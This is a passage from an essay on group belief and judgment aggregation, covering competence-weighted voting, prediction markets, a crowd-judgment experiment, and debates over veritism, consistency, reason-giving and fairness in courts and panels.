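So far all the voters have been equally competent. If they are not, we can calculate how much weight each should get. Suppose a proposition has a prior probability of 1/2 and the voters' errors are independent. A "yes" from a voter with competence pᵢ is pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if the proposition is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds of the proposition by that ratio. A "no" divides the odds by the same ratio. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and each voter gets the weight

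wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The group should answer "yes" if the "yes" votes have more total weight than the "no" votes, because no other way of using the votes is right more often.

For example, suppose an expert has competence 0.9 and two colleagues have competence 0.6. The expert's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each colleague's is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The colleagues have a combined weight of only 0.81, so the group should follow the expert even when both of them disagree. It will then be right 90% of the time. An unweighted majority is right if the expert and at least one colleague are right, or if the expert is wrong and both colleagues are right:

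0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792

Giving everyone an equal vote therefore lowers the success rate from 90% to 79%. If each colleague had competence 0.8 instead, their combined weight would be 2.77, enough to overrule the expert. The majority would then be right 93% of the time, more often than the expert alone. Whether a group may defer to one member for the sake of accuracy is a separate question.

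The formula requires the group to know how competent each voter is. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, observe that groups may have reason to weight everyone equally when expertise is hard to identify. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, in *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy*, propose a rule for groups that know only who is more accurate than whom. The group counts the experts' answers in order, starting with the most accurate expert, and picks the answer that had the largest lead at any point in the count. If five experts in order of accuracy answer yes, yes, no, no, no, "yes" leads by two after the second expert and "no" never leads by more than one, so the group answers "yes" even though most of the experts said "no".

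For each answer, this rule considers all the competences that fit the ranking and finds the most by which the votes could be less probable if that answer is true than if the other is. It then picks the answer with the smaller maximum. If the group instead finds the lowest probability the votes could have under each answer, and picks the answer for which this is higher, the result is the same as majority voting, apart from ties. So a ranking alone doesn't determine whether the top two experts should prevail.

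### Dividing the questions among the members

Competence may also depend on how much a person has to judge. In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss consider a hiring committee that has one day to decide whether two of a candidate's papers are both excellent. One professor reads only the first paper and considers it excellent. The other two read both and think only the second is excellent.

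Terzopoulou and Endriss assume that people are more accurate when they judge one paper instead of two, and prove that the best rule weights each professor by the log-odds of their accuracy. If the professors who read both papers each have an accuracy of 0.6, the professor who read only one outweighs them combined when that professor's accuracy is above 0.69. The committee should therefore hire the candidate if that professor's accuracy is 0.75, but not if it is 0.65.

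A committee could also plan who reads what. With three members, it could ask everyone to read both papers, or ask one member to read only the first, another only the second, and the third to read both. If members who read both have competence 0.6, the committee judges each paper correctly 64.8% of the time under the first plan. Under the second plan, the committee always adopts the verdict of the specialist, the member who read only that paper, so this plan is better if specialists have a competence above 0.648.

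For larger groups, the best assignment depends on how much accuracy people lose by judging both questions. Suppose a committee has five members, and specialists, who judge only one question, have competence 0.6. If competence falls to 0.52 for people who judge both, the committee does best by assigning two specialists to each question and having the fifth member judge both. It then gets each question right 61% of the time, compared with 54% if everybody judges both. If competence falls only to 0.58, having everybody judge both is slightly better, at 64.7% compared with 63.8%. Terzopoulou and Endriss's table lists the assignment with specialists as best in this case too, which conflicts with the direct calculation.

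The weights also affect whether people report honestly. Members who want the group to be right have no reason to misreport if the others are honest. But members who want the group to agree with them may gain by hiding one of their opinions, because the rule will then treat them as specialists and give their other opinion more weight. A committee can prevent this by fixing in advance who judges which question.

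### Voting and betting

A betting market might assign suitable weights without anyone measuring the voters' competence. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) compares the two methods mathematically. In the model, each person receives an independent signal, knows how reliable it is, and has the same amount of money to bet. A contract pays £1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. The group answers "yes" if the contract's equilibrium price is above 50p.

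The market's answer depends on how people bet. If they care only about their expected winnings, they generally stake all their money, and the market always gives the same answer as an unweighted majority. If they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, they bet more when they are more confident, and the equilibrium price is the average of their credences. The market then gives the same answer as a vote weighted by each person's competence minus 1/2. Airiau and colleagues show that a suitable tax on winnings would bring the weights as close as we like to the optimal log-odds weights.

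In one of their examples, five people have competences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and only the first and last receive a signal for "yes". A majority votes "no". Their credences in "yes" are 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.52, so the market with logarithmic bettors narrowly favours "yes", as does a vote with optimal weights. In another example, one person with competence 0.8 disagrees with three who have competence 0.6. The average credence is exactly 0.5, so the logarithmic market results in a tie, while the optimal weights favour the more competent person's answer.

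The two kinds of weights correspond to the two pooling formulas. With only two worlds, an equally weighted geometric pool has log-odds equal to the average of the members' log-odds. If each member's credence matches their competence, this pool therefore favors the same answer as the optimal weighted vote. The linear pool sometimes doesn't, because it gives very confident members less influence. All these equivalences assume that people know their own reliability, which is demanding outside a mathematical model.

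### A test with real people

In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of combining people's probabilities. They asked 376 people online to each judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. One claim was that the first handheld digital calculator dates from the 1960s. A method counted as right about a claim if its combined probability fell on the correct side of one half.

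| Method | Ratings per claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 1 | 62% |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | about 70% |
| Linear pool | 100 | about 75% |
| Geometric pool | 50 or more | about 77% |
| Geometric pool after correcting each person's calibration | 50 or more | about 82% |
| Statistical model of how each person rates claims | 50 or more | about 83% |

If people's errors had been independent, a majority of 100 people with competence 0.62 would have been right about 99% of the time. The actual figure of about 70% suggests that many people were wrong about the same claims, as in the example with misleading questions.

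The linear pool did better than majority voting because it used people's degrees of confidence, and the geometric pool did better still. The largest improvement came from correcting each person's calibration separately. Applying the same correction to everyone did not improve accuracy. To make the individual corrections, Stinson and colleagues used 600 claims with known answers to estimate how often claims were true when each person gave them a particular rating. Someone whose ratings had nothing to do with the truth would then have no influence, just as a voter with competence 0.5 gets a log-odds weight of zero.

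The statistical model achieved a similar result without using any known answers. It alternates between estimating which claims are true and estimating how each person rates true and false claims, using each estimate to improve the other. But it needs many ratings from each person.

Some methods gave the wrong degree of confidence even when they picked the right side. Multiplying people's odds, which would be correct for independent evidence, produced probabilities that were much too extreme. The linear and geometric pools produced probabilities that were not extreme enough. These errors make no difference when the threshold is one half, but they would for a group that uses the Brier rule, which requires a credence above 0.75 when there are two worlds. Such a group would suspend judgment too often if it used either pool and too rarely if it multiplied the odds. Stinson and colleagues could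 correct the probabilities using a small separate set of claims with known answers.

Stinson and colleagues also varied the feedback and imaginary rewards that participants received, and found no significant effect on the accuracy of two of the methods they compared across these conditions. But the participants did not discuss the claims, and general knowledge may differ from the problems that juries and expert panels face. The experiment also treated each claim separately, so it doesn't test how well groups do when they must keep connected beliefs consistent.

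## Should group beliefs be judged by truth alone?

If a group should want only truth from its beliefs, the obvious way to compare procedures is to count right answers, as Stinson and colleagues did. But a court might reach more correct verdicts by ignoring some of its judges, or by giving reasons that contradict its conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether these practices are faults in themselves or only when they lead to error.

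### Veritism

*Veritism* is the view that only true belief has basic epistemic value and only false belief has basic epistemic disvalue. On this view, consistency and open debate matter only because they help people believe truths and avoid falsehoods. Alvin Goldman, who named the view, uses it to evaluate institutions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes how he compares legal systems by the correct verdicts they produce and concludes that civil-law systems, which use trained judges and exclude less evidence, do better on balance than common-law systems with lay juries.

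*Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality* (Goldman 2004) argues that people want the truth out of curiosity and because it helps them achieve practical goals. Goldman contrasts this focus on truth with the work of Christian List and Philip Pettit, who ask how a group can keep its judgments rational. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, different FBI agents knew about different suspects who were taking flying lessons, but nobody in Washington put the reports together. As far as the public record shows, no agent or official held inconsistent beliefs, so checking for consistency would have revealed nothing wrong. A veritist, who judges beliefs by their truth, can say that the officials were ignorant of something they needed to know and look for the cause in how the bureau passed on and combined reports.

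Goldman acknowledges that List and Pettit did not offer a complete theory of how groups should form beliefs. *Group Knowledge and Group Rationality* (2005) treats rationality and knowledge as separate challenges for a group's procedure, so the FBI case shows that consistency is not enough, but not that it is unimportant.

Veritists can also derive some familiar requirements from accuracy alone. Suppose a panel has a credence of 0.8 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, which add up to more than 1. Its total Brier score is 0.13 if it rains and 1.13 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would score 0.125 and 1.125, so they are more accurate whether or not it rains. James Joyce proved that, for the Brier score and some others, every set of credences that breaks the probability rules is less accurate in every possible case than some set that obeys them. The panel therefore has a reason to obey those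 rules even if it cares only about accuracy.

Consistency of plain beliefs does not follow in the same way. The dam engineers' contradictory answers had the fewest expected errors, and no other set of answers was at least as accurate in every world. A veritist who scores each proposition separately must therefore either accept the contradiction or show that it leads to errors elsewhere.

Judging group beliefs by truth alone still leaves open how to score them. Goldman gives 1 point for believing a true answer, 0.5 for suspending judgment and 0 for rejecting it. Apart from its scale, this is the score for plain beliefs that rewards a true belief as much as it penalizes a false one. But Goldman also gives x points for a credence of x in a true answer. This is equivalent to scoring credences by their absolute distance from the truth, so it is not strictly proper.

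Another objection is that true beliefs can be worth little if people acquire them in the wrong way. Sosa, in *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*, imagines Big Brother brainwashing us into believing everything in an encyclopedia. Even if every entry is true, Sosa denies that this would be wholly good, either morally or epistemically. Requiring a reliable method does not obviously help, because brainwashing people with an accurate encyclopedia reliably gives them true beliefs. Pritchard (2021), in *In Defence of Veritism*, notes that some philosophers now recognise several basic epistemic goods, while others replace truth with knowledge or understanding.

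### Closure as a separate requirement

Levi, Leitgeb, and Wang and Kim all give accuracy a role, but none of them derives every other requirement from it. In Levi's theory, a scientist chooses one of several competing hypotheses or leaves some of them open. Every option is a belief core, so the resulting beliefs are always consistent and closed. Levi scores the options by two goals, truth and relief from agnosticism, and lets people balance them differently.

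A simple score of this kind gives 1 point if the core contains the true world and adds the fraction of worlds that the core excludes. Suppose four worlds have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Naming the first world has an expected score of 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15, while suspending judgment entirely scores 1. The group would therefore name the first world, even though it is probably not the actual one. Under the Brier rule, the group would suspend judgment. Closure alone does not prevent a group from being reckless, so defenders of closure still need to decide how much weight to give to being informative.

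Requiring closure can lower a group's expected score slightly or greatly. Suppose an accident inquiry has made 100 findings, and an auditor proves that exactly one is false but can't tell which. Each finding has a probability of 0.99. If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 9, believing all 100 findings is certain to score 99 − 9 = 90 points, but it is inconsistent with what the auditor proved. The best closed alternative keeps 98 findings and suspends judgment on the other two, with an expected score of 88.2. But the inquiry must then also believe that the false finding is one of those two, which has a probability of only 0.02. If it treats all the findings alike, as the suspension principle requires, it must suspend judgment on every one and score 0.

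In return, readers can safely combine the group's beliefs. Suppose an inquiry publishes every finding with a probability of at least 0.9. If a reader's argument relies on ten independent findings, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is only 0.35. By contrast, anything the reader validly deduces from beliefs chosen by the Brier rule is more likely true than false.

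Planning raises the same problem. Suppose a council assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of three claims: an evacuation road is clear, a bridge is open, and a shelter has space. The evacuation needs all three to be true, and their joint probability could be as low as 0.4. A veritist can answer that the council should calculate the joint probability from its pooled credence instead of reasoning from a list of beliefs. The council can do this, but a bus company that has seen only the list cannot.

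This argument gives veritists a reason to want closed public statements, because closed statements protect readers from false conclusions. Since that reason depends on the value of truth, the argument doesn't show that closure matters independently of truth. Anyone who makes that stronger claim must explain what is wrong with an unclosed set of beliefs that will mislead nobody. One answer is that a group with such beliefs has not made up its mind, since it asserts the premises of an argument but refuses to accept the conclusion.

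### Giving reasons

A group that holds power over people may owe them reasons as well as correct decisions. Suppose a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One of three judges accepts only the first condition, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. In this case, known as a discursive dilemma, the defendant wins a vote on liability, but the claimant can point out that a majority accepted each condition.

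As Goldman reports, Pettit argues that any group with a lasting purpose will face problems like this, because it must decide connected questions over time. The court might rule in March that the contract was valid and in June that the defendant broke it. If the judges then ignore those rulings when they vote on liability in September, they will reject a claim that the rulings support. To avoid this, they must sometimes reach a conclusion that most of them individually reject. Pettit takes this as a reason to regard such a group as an agent distinct from its members.

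Voting on the premises can make a group's conclusion less accurate. In the tenure example with three voters of competence 0.6, premise voting gave the right decision slightly less often than conclusion voting. Veritists can reply that the comparison should include accuracy on the premises, since people also want to know, in the court example, whether there was a valid contract. The table uses the same numbers for the court and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for suspending judgment.

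| What the court announces | Expected score out of 3 | Can contradict itself |
|---|---|---|
| The majority view on all three questions | 2.03 | Yes |
| The majority view on the premises and what follows from it | 2.01 | No |
| The majority view on liability only | 1.73 | No |

Including the premises in the accuracy score gives veritists a reason to prefer premise voting to announcing only a verdict. But announcing all three majority views scores slightly higher, and someone who cares only about this score must prefer it. The dispute is therefore about whether a court may risk contradicting itself to gain 0.02 of a correct answer. Most people would surely say no, though a veritist can point out that contradictory judgments cause further errors when later courts rely on them.

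Premise voting may also give reasons that hardly anyone holds. In the contract case, only one judge accepts the whole argument for liability. The court can state a valid argument, but the other two judges would have to defend a conclusion they think is wrong. Elkin and Pettigrew note that groups, and possibly their individual members, are "answerable for the opinions they voice", so it matters whose reasons the group gives.

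Goldman raises a related problem for rules based only on members' votes. One person may accept a premise because they saw the event, another because they imagined it. A procedure that treats the two votes alike ignores the members' grounds, even if the group can present its conclusion as a tidy argument. Someone who values answerability should therefore want the judges to exchange evidence before they vote.

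Not every group needs to give reasons. In a honeybee colony, a forager without a food source usually follows a single dancing bee and then flies to the place the dance indicates. No bee compares all the sources, but the colony distributes its foragers in proportion to how profitable the sources are. Goldman suggests that we might credit the colony with a belief about how to forage. If so, that belief can be right even if no one can defend it. The demand for reasons is much stronger for a court, because the people it judges are entitled to challenge its decisions.

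### Giving every member a say

Deferring to experts can make a group more accurate, but it gives members unequal influence. Goldman imagines a weather bureau with five independent forecasters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. An equal vote is right 87.7% of the time, always following one expert is right 90% of the time, and the best weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Over a year, the equal vote would produce about 18 more wrong forecasts than the weighted one. Goldman concludes that equal weights are plausible in democratic theory but not when the aim is to find the truth.

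The weighted vote still gives every forecaster some influence. But if a bureau had one expert and only much weaker colleagues, the most accurate rule could be to follow the expert alone, as it was for the expert with two colleagues of competence 0.6. A veritist should accept this, but someone who thinks a group's belief must respond to its members' opinions has a reason to object, because the bureau's forecast would then be just one person's.

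The objection seems weak for a weather bureau, because the forecasters work for the public, and people deciding whether to take an umbrella care little how much influence each forecaster had. The objection is stronger when a group's members must live under its decision. The political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Fairness alone doesn't explain why we should vote rather than toss a coin, which would also be fair. For Estlund, democratic procedures have authority partly because they are acceptable to the people subject to them and partly because they tend to do better than chance.

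Fabienne Peter gives fairness a larger role. On her view, the legitimacy of a democratic decision depends on whether people deliberate on fair terms, not on whether the decision matches a correct answer that exists independently of the procedure. Fair terms include treating one another as possible sources of knowledge. Ignoring the weaker members because of their records would then need a justification that they could accept, however accurate the expert was.

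Both theories are mainly about political decisions, so applying them to beliefs means extending them. A town council could accept an engineer's opinion that a bridge is unsafe and still give every councillor an equal vote on whether to replace it. Wang similarly gives priority to truth and consistency when groups combine beliefs, and to fairness when they combine preferences or moral judgments. Beliefs and decisions are harder to separate for a jury, because its finding of fact largely settles what happens to the defendant.

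A procedure can also respect members' opinions without counting votes. Boyer-Kassem, in *Beyond Numbers*, considers scientists who grade hypotheses in words instead of giving probabilities. Suppose one scientist grades hypothesis A "fair" and B "good", another grades A "poor" and B "fair", and a third grades A "excellent" and B "poor". Two of the three prefer B. But both hypotheses receive one "fair" and one "poor", and A's remaining grade is "excellent" while B's is only "good". Boyer-Kassem argues that the group should therefore rank A above B.

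This argument relies on the idea that the same collection of grades should count in the same way, whoever gave them, and not on how often the rule leads to the truth. Goldman's objection to equal weights applies here too. If the scientist who graded A "excellent" is often wrong, a group that wants the truth has a reason to prefer B.

### One falsehood for many truths

If true beliefs are worth promoting, it might be right to accept one falsehood for the sake of many truths. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, considers this a fatal problem for theories that justify beliefs by how well they promote goals such as true belief. In one example, an atheist scientist can get a grant from a religious organisation only by coming to believe in God. The grant would pay for research that leads to many true beliefs, so believing in God would promote the truth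 overall. Yet few people would say that the belief was epistemically justified.

In Hilary Greaves's example about credences, Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children indoors can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a probability of 1/2 of coming out to play. If she is certain that the child is not there, all ten will come out. Being certain that the child is there, with a credence of 1/2 that each of the others will come out, gives her an expected Brier score of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Being certain that the child is not there and that the other ten will come out gives her a score of only 1.

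These examples do not affect a group that selects beliefs under a fixed credence. When the group calculates the expected inaccuracy of a belief core, it weights each world by a probability that does not depend on the core. The calculation therefore leaves out the scientist's future discoveries and any changes in the world that a belief would cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls views that leave out such effects "restricted consequentialism". These views need care when an announcement can change the facts. If a regulator's statement that a bank will fail could cause the failure, the regulator should not treat the probability of failure as fixed.

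Berker objects that the restriction has no clear motivation. If true beliefs are valuable, why should a group ignore those it will acquire later? A group can reply that deciding what to believe on its present evidence is separate from deciding which research to pursue, and that future discoveries are relevant only to the second decision.

The restriction still allows trade-offs between beliefs that the group adopts at the same time. Suppose someone knows that exactly one of three equally plausible claims is false. Believing all three guarantees two true beliefs and one false one. If a true belief gains as much as a false one loses, this scores better than suspending judgment. Berker thinks that believing all three would plainly be unjustified, and that the person should suspend judgment until one of the claims looks less plausible than the others. A heavier penalty for false beliefs only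 increases the number of claims needed to produce the same problem. If a false belief loses nine times as much as a true one gains, believing eleven equally plausible claims, exactly one of which is false, still scores 10 − 9 = 1.

The threshold rule is therefore open to the objection even under a fixed credence. The Brier rule for closed beliefs gives the answer Berker wants. The three worlds, one for each claim that might be false, are equally likely, so the group suspends judgment on all three claims.

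However, closure does not always prevent such trades. Under the Hamming rule, the dam engineers gave the denial of the conditional a credence of only 0.4, but they accepted it because this allowed them to believe two propositions that were more probable. The Brier rule prevents that trade because it never selects a belief with a probability of one half or less. But other propositions can still affect what the group believes, as when considering a biased coin as well made the forecasting panel stop believing that it would rain.

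Berker mentions that a theory could avoid the objection by evaluating only complete systems of belief, but argues that it would then no longer tell us whether to hold any particular belief. The Brier rule evaluates complete sets of beliefs. This seems acceptable for a panel that must approve a whole report, where each sentence is included because it is part of the best report available. It is less satisfying if a reader asks why the panel did not say that it would rain and the panel can explain the omission only by citing a claim about a coin.

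How serious this problem is depends on why propositions should be "separate". Berker models the idea on ethics, where many people think it wrong to harm one person to benefit others. Piller replies that propositions, unlike people, cannot complain about how they are treated, although he accepts that Berker's principle might have some other source. Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, argues that even if we can make sense of the comparison with persons, it does not support a ban on trade-offs. These replies weaken the analogy, but the verdicts in Berker's examples remain plausible without it.

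The objection also applies to judging procedures by their success rates. Suppose a group answers "not prime" whenever asked whether a whole number is prime. It would be right about 92% of the numbers up to a million, but its belief that 7 is not prime would still be unjustified. A department that rejects every tenure candidate has the same fault. Veritists can respond by giving more weight to the truths the group most needs to find, such as which candidates are suitable, but they then concede that a success rate alone is not enough.

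### Verdicts and the cost of mistakes

A criminal court should not treat all errors alike, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Suppose it is ten times as bad. If the jury's credence in guilt is p, convicting has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) and acquitting has an expected loss of p. The jury should convict only if p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If p is 0.85, the jury should acquit, even though it would believe the defendant is guilty under the Brier rule with two worlds.

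One way to remove the mismatch is to include the harm done by each kind of error in the measure of inaccuracy. Suppose a correct belief gains 1 point, wrongly believing in guilt loses 10 and wrongly believing in innocence loses 2. The jury would then believe in guilt when its probability is above 0.91 and in innocence when its probability is above 0.67. These thresholds may be suitable for deciding whom to punish. But a public inquiry that used them would declare someone innocent on much weaker evidence than it would need to declare them guilty, which could easily mislead readers who wanted to know what had happened.

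Leaving the harm of errors out of the accuracy measure treats a verdict as an act rather than a belief, which fits how courts work. If the evidence makes it 0.85 probable that the defendant did it, a civil court, which requires only a balance of probabilities, could hold the defendant liable while a criminal court acquitted. The two courts need not disagree about what happened. Similarly, if exactly one of two suspects committed a crime and the evidence does not favour either, a jury should acquit both. If an acquittal expressed a belief in innocence, the jury would be contradicting itself.

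But if a verdict is an act, the jury can choose it using only its credence, without a plain belief about guilt. This weakens the argument that groups need plain beliefs to guide their actions. Treating announcements as acts also suits some cases better than others. When a panel declares a drug safe, it is both stating a belief and doing something with serious consequences. Boyer-Kassem notes that Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas have questioned whether we can separate factual judgments from value judgments. Rudner argued that scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be.

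A panel can partly avoid the problem by publishing its credence, so that others can weigh the consequences of error for themselves. The problem remains when the panel decides how much evidence to collect before reporting.

Treating verdicts as acts also gives the objection to trade-offs its original moral force. Imagine that eleven of twelve prisoners took part in an attack and nothing distinguishes the one who did not. Each is guilty with probability 11/12, which is above the conviction threshold of 10/11. Convicting all twelve gives a loss of 10 and acquitting them all gives a loss of 11, so minimising expected loss favours knowingly convicting an innocent person. That person would have the kind of complaint that Piller says a proposition cannot have. A more accurate credence would not answer the complaint, because the court already knows that one of its verdicts would be false.

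### Questions with no truth to find

Expected inaccuracy makes sense only if the group's belief is true in some worlds and false in others. The belief that a wall is cracked meets this condition, but the belief that one wine is better than another may not, and Boyer-Kassem sets such questions aside. If a club must choose a wine and there is no fact about which is best, no choice can be closer to the truth than another, and the members can reasonably judge the procedure by its fairness.

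Many questions have factual parts even if the final choice is not a factual matter. A town's residents may disagree about whether a park is worth more than a library, but what each would cost and how many people would use it are factual questions. The town can judge its beliefs about these by accuracy and vote fairly on the rest. Goldman finds a factual question even in ordinary elections, because each voter can be right or wrong about which of two candidates would serve their own interests better. If every voter is right, the majority's choice will serve most voters better than the other candidate would.

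The division is less clear when the group sets the standard itself. For example, whether a candidate is good enough for tenure depends on the quality of their work and on what the department counts as good enough. The department must settle that standard before anyone can measure how often it is right, and it can't use accuracy to choose the standard.

### Where the positions part

If two procedures are equally accurate, a veritist can choose the fairer or more consistent one. The positions conflict only when a group must give up some accuracy to get something else, so only cases where that loss is clear would change people's minds.

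To find out why someone values closure, we can imagine that every reader of a report also has the group's full pooled credence and can use it correctly. No reader would then draw an improbable conclusion from the group's beliefs. If the person still considers an unclosed report defective, they value closure for its own sake; if they now see nothing wrong with it, they valued closure as a safeguard against such conclusions. A veritist could come to support closure in most public statements if evidence showed that groups with inconsistent records make more mistakes later.

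A court that issues more accurate verdicts when it keeps its reasons secret would test whether giving reasons matters apart from accuracy. A veritist should favour secrecy if the gain in accuracy is real and lasting. Evidence that published reasons help appeal courts correct mistakes would weaken the veritist's case for secrecy, but only by showing that openness is more accurate. Defenders of answerability can object to secrecy without that evidence, because they think a person who loses a case is owed an explanation even when the court is right.

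Evidence that democratic procedures do no better than chance would remove part of Estlund's case for their authority, but it would not directly affect Peter's, since she does not measure legitimacy against an independent correct answer. A critic of Peter would have to show that such an answer exists and that missing it makes the decision less legitimate. That seems easier to show for the dam than for the choice between a park and a library, because engineers who discuss the wall fairly can still be wrong about whether it is cracked.
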